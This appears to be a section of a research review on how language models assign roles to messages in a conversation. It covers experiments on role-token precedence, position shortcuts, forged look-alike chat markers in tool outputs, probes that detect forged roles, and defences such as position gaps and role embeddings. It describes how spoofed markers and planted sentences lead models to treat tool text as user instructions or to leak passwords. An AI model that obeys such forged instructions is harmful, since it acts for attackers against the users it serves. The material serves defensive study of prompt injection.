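Role tokens had their intended effect most clearly when the policy came last. gpt-oss followed a developer message placed after the competing line in 88% of conflicts, compared with 54% to 63% when the same labeled text was in a user message. OpenAI trained these models to rank system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and the training evidently had some effect. Qwen 3 also followed a system message more often when it came last, by 20 to 48 percentage points, but it did so in a majority of conflicts in only three of ten settings. Qwen 3.5 could not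 be tested this way because its template rejects a system message that isn't first.

A wider set of conflicts shows the same split between model families. When a policy at the start, in its real role, conflicted with later lines, the Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time, the Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. The gpt-oss models often asked a question instead of acting, and counting replies that followed neither line lowers their figures to 35% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger.

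The Qwen models do make some use of their system messages. Qwen3.5-27B can evidently use one to interpret later text, but doesn't reliably give it priority over that text. In another test, the system message contained only a rule that lower priority numbers take precedence, and two user messages gave conflicting instructions with priority numbers. With written reasoning, the model followed this rule in 98.5% of the replies that chose an instruction. In direct conflicts, it followed a policy in the system message only 35% of the time.

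A marker can therefore strongly affect a model's behavior without having the effect its designers wanted. A header marks the end of one message, the start of another, and who wrote the new one. Training can attach a behavior to any of these signals. If most training conversations reward a model for following the latest message, a new header becomes a cue for recency, whatever role it names. In many of these models, changing the markers changed behavior but moved it away from what the system role calls for.

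### Position and task type as substitutes for the role

A model fine-tuned on conflicts between roles may learn an easier rule than using the role tokens. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned to resist user instructions that override the system's. They put a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints in either the user message or the system message. A system message may change its own rules, so a model that tracks roles should respond differently in the two cases. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 74%. Fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to the role, probably because it learned to reject a certain kind of sentence wherever it appeared.

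To rule out this kind of memorization, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples. Each had a task in the system message and ambiguous text in the user message. If the task was to classify questions and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?", the right reply was "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question. They then tested the model on attempts to override a password check in the system message.

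The model improved, but partly by learning which kinds of task to obey. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its replies stayed largely the same. For instance, it followed a request to check grammar even when the request came from the user. After the researchers added swapped examples to the training data, with replies that ignored the user's text, the model's resistance to attempts to extract the password rose from 33% to 96%, and to attempts to force access from 33% to 72%.

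The retrained model had another shortcut. It became much more likely to obey the user when a few general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", came before the password task in the system message. In a simplified version of the test, accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences did less harm when they came after the task. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model prioritized whatever was closest to the beginning of the text.

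They tested this by changing only the position numbers that the model uses to encode word order, so that the password task appeared further from the start. As this distance grew, the model gradually stopped treating the task as an instruction. Inserting empty tokens had a similar effect. The jump in position numbers could do some harm because it is unfamiliar to the model, but distance is the better explanation because both methods gave similar results.

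Wang and colleagues guess that attention sinks are involved. Models become very good at marking the initial tokens during pre-training, when they see few chat markers. The researchers did not test this, and the known sink circuits single out one token, which doesn't by itself explain an effect that fades gradually with distance.

This Llama model gives early text too much authority, while Laddha and colleagues' Qwen models usually follow a later message over an early policy. Training probably explains the difference. In Wang and colleagues' data, the instruction to follow always came in the first message, so a rule based on position worked as well as one based on the role token.

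### A lookup that would solve the problem

Tracking roles is not hard for a transformer. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, prove that two attention layers with one head each are enough to find the true role of the message before a reply. Each message in their setting consists of a start marker, a role token, a colon, the content and an end marker. The lookup has three steps:

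1. In the first layer, each token attends to the token just before it and records whether that was a real start marker.
2. In the second layer, the position that writes the reply attends to the latest "user" or "tool" token with such a record.
3. The head copies the role from that token.

A web page in a tool message may contain the word "user", but that word doesn't follow a real start marker, so the lookup passes over it. The second layer gives each earlier position $j$ the score

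$$S_j = \kappa j + \beta\,(n_j + s_j^{\text{real}} + \eta\, s_j^{\text{fake}})$$

$n_j$ is one for the words "user" and "tool" wherever they occur, and zero otherwise. $s_j^{\text{real}}$ is one if the token follows a real start marker, and $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is one if it follows a look-alike. The constant $\kappa$ gives later tokens more weight, $\beta$ is large, and $\eta$ sets how much a look-alike counts.

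Suppose $\kappa = 1$ and $\beta = 100$. In a tool message, the real role token is at position 3 and scores 203. The message's content includes the word "user" at position 40, after a look-alike marker. If $\eta = 0$, this word scores 140 and the head correctly picks "tool". If $\eta = 1$, it scores 240 and the head picks "user".

In a conversation without look-alikes, $s_j^{\text{fake}}$ is zero everywhere, so $\eta$ doesn't affect the model's computation. Training on such conversations therefore can't distinguish the correct lookup from the one that accepts forgeries.

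The same network can also infer the role from content. With other settings, its first layer averages how much more likely each nearby word is in a user message than in a tool message. In ordinary conversations, content and markers nearly always agree, so a model can predict well with either rule or a mixture of the two.

### Content, real markers and look-alikes

Edelman and colleagues built a test called "Who Said What" to find out which cues existing models use. They show a model a conversation, quote a few words that occur in it exactly once, and ask whether the message with those words was a tool result. One version makes the content misleading by joining several real messages from different roles into a single message, with no markers between them. The other makes the structure misleading by surrounding part of a message with look-alike markers, and it fills the messages with random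 web text so that the content gives no clue.

The models relied on the two cues to different degrees. Misleading content hardly ever caused errors in Gemini 3.6 Flash, but look-alike markers did. GPT-5.4 made more errors with misleading content than with look-alikes. These comparisons are rough, because the results depend on how the question is worded and the researchers chose the most effective look-alike for each model. When text inside a tool's output combined both cues, every model tested often treated it as a message from the user.

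To see how training could produce these habits, they trained a small transformer with two layers on artificial conversations. User and tool messages drew their tokens from different distributions, and the model had to reply differently to each. Training had three stages:

| Stage | Data | What the trained model attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 90% of conversations without markers, 10% with markers made of ordinary tokens | not reported |
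| Instruction tuning | real start and end markers, content that fits the role | nearby content |
| Adversarial training | as above, but half the conversations have a message with the other role's content | role tokens at the start of messages |

After instruction tuning, the model handled normal conversations almost perfectly and look-alike markers correctly, but it failed on a tool message with user-like content. Adversarial training removed this weakness and shifted attention from content to structure. The model then failed on look-alike markers it had previously handled correctly, because it attended to any role token after something resembling a start marker. The researchers averaged attention patterns over 64 trained copies, so the result doesn't depend on a single run. Models with three layers made similar errors.

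The toy model's pre-training data specifically encouraged it to treat look-alikes as real markers, because the markers made of ordinary tokens in that data were genuine. This assumption is reasonable, since the web text that large models learn from also contains chat transcripts with typed labels. But the toy experiment can't show how often such labels occur in web text or how much they matter.

Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on "Who Said What" in two ways, once against misleading content and once against look-alike markers. They tested both versions on forgeries that neither had seen in training:

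| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading content | Trained against look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Look-alikes of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other look-alikes | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training against look-alikes generalized well to new forgeries, including ones in Qwen's own format. However, the model still got every answer wrong on the tests with misleading content, so it had not learned the correct lookup, which ignores content. It had apparently learned to discount look-alikes while still relying on content when none were present.

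### Probes trained on whole conversations

Edelman and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether a token belongs to a tool message. They filled multi-turn conversations with random tokens, using the real chat templates of Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, so the content gave no information about the role. The content was also uninformative for the role probes of Ye and colleagues, which used natural text in single messages.

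The new probes detected forged roles in over 99% of the tool outputs that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts, with no false alarms on clean outputs. The researchers also trained more than 100 probes per model in the style of Ye and colleagues, but the best of these did worse.

Although the training data contained no forged markers, when a tool's output imitated a conversation, an example probe classified the fake user and assistant messages as coming from outside the tool and the imitated tool output as tool text. Look-alike markers therefore seem to change the hidden states much as real ones do, which would explain why a model confuses them. The detector also worked on forgeries that relied on content alone, so style must move the states in a similar direction. As with the earlier probes, this doesn't prove that the model has only one representation for both cues.

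Asking a model which role it assigns to a text is less reliable than probing its hidden states. At first, both models' answers about quoted passages matched the probes perfectly, and both models attributed every forgery to someone other than the tool. The researchers then added a sentence to the forged text that told the model to describe all messages as tool output. After that, Gemma attributed none of the forgeries to someone other than the tool and Qwen only 25%, while the probes still flagged all of them.

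### Giving every token a sign of its role

A role token appears only at the start of a message, so attention has to carry its information to all the text that follows. Several proposed remedies give the model a cue about the role at every token.

Wang and colleagues changed the tokens' position numbers and left the text the same. If the system message ends at position 8, the next token normally has position 9. They added a gap of 512, so the next token had position 521 and numbering continued from there. In Llama, the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between their positions. The gap increases this distance for tokens on opposite sides of the boundary, but not for tokens within the same message.

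They compared the gap with a simpler remedy, which trained the vectors of the header tokens themselves. These are the shares of attacks that each fine-tuned model resisted, using the original data without swapped examples:

| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained header tokens | Position gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, password extraction | 33% | 35% | 62% |
| Llama, forced access | 33% | 32% | 37% |
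| Gemma 2 9B, password extraction | 70% | 75% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B, forced access | 37% | 37% | 50% |

Training the header tokens hardly helped, which suggests that the problem wasn't just that the model had trouble recognizing the markers. The position gap helped more, although it lowered Llama's resistance from 90% to 85% on one easier set of attacks. Accuracy on harmless password checks stayed about the same. For Llama, adding swapped examples to the training data helped far more than the gap, raising resistance to 96% and 72% on the two attacks in the table. Combining the swapped examples with the gap also helped the model handle extra sentences before the password task.

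A gap shows that two pieces of text belong to different messages, but not who wrote them. This experiment had only one system message and one user message, so their order was enough to identify who wrote each one. In a long conversation with several users' messages and tool outputs, the model would need a cue that differs by role.

Role embeddings provide one. In the version by Wu and colleagues, called Instructional Segment Embedding and described in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), the model learns one vector per role and adds it to every token of that role at the input:

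$$h_i^{(0)} = E(x_i) + S(r_i)$$

Here $E(x_i)$ is the usual vector for token $x_i$, and $S(r_i)$ is the vector for its role, such as system, user, data or output. The software assigns $r_i$ from the message's true source. Typing a look-alike marker into a tool's output doesn't change $r_i$, so each token of the forged message still carries the vector for data.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a cue of this kind is necessary because a position number encodes where a token is, not who wrote it, and an attacker can copy a marker that belongs to the shared vocabulary. The objection to markers holds only if the software lets outside text produce the real token, which careful tokenization prevents. Look-alikes are different tokens, but they succeed because the model responds to them similarly to how it responds to the real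 ones.

The paper requires a tag that outside text can't write and that stays intact through every layer. It cites an early example, ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings from the first layer on. ASIDE meets the first condition, but it is less clear whether it meets the second, because later layers can still change or overwrite what the embeddings contain.

According to Edelman and colleagues, the studies of role embeddings and position gaps reported better resistance to injected instructions but did not test forged markers. That test matters because a model could receive the correct role vector at every token and still learn to infer the role from style, since the vector, the markers and the style of the text all indicate the same role in ordinary training conversations.
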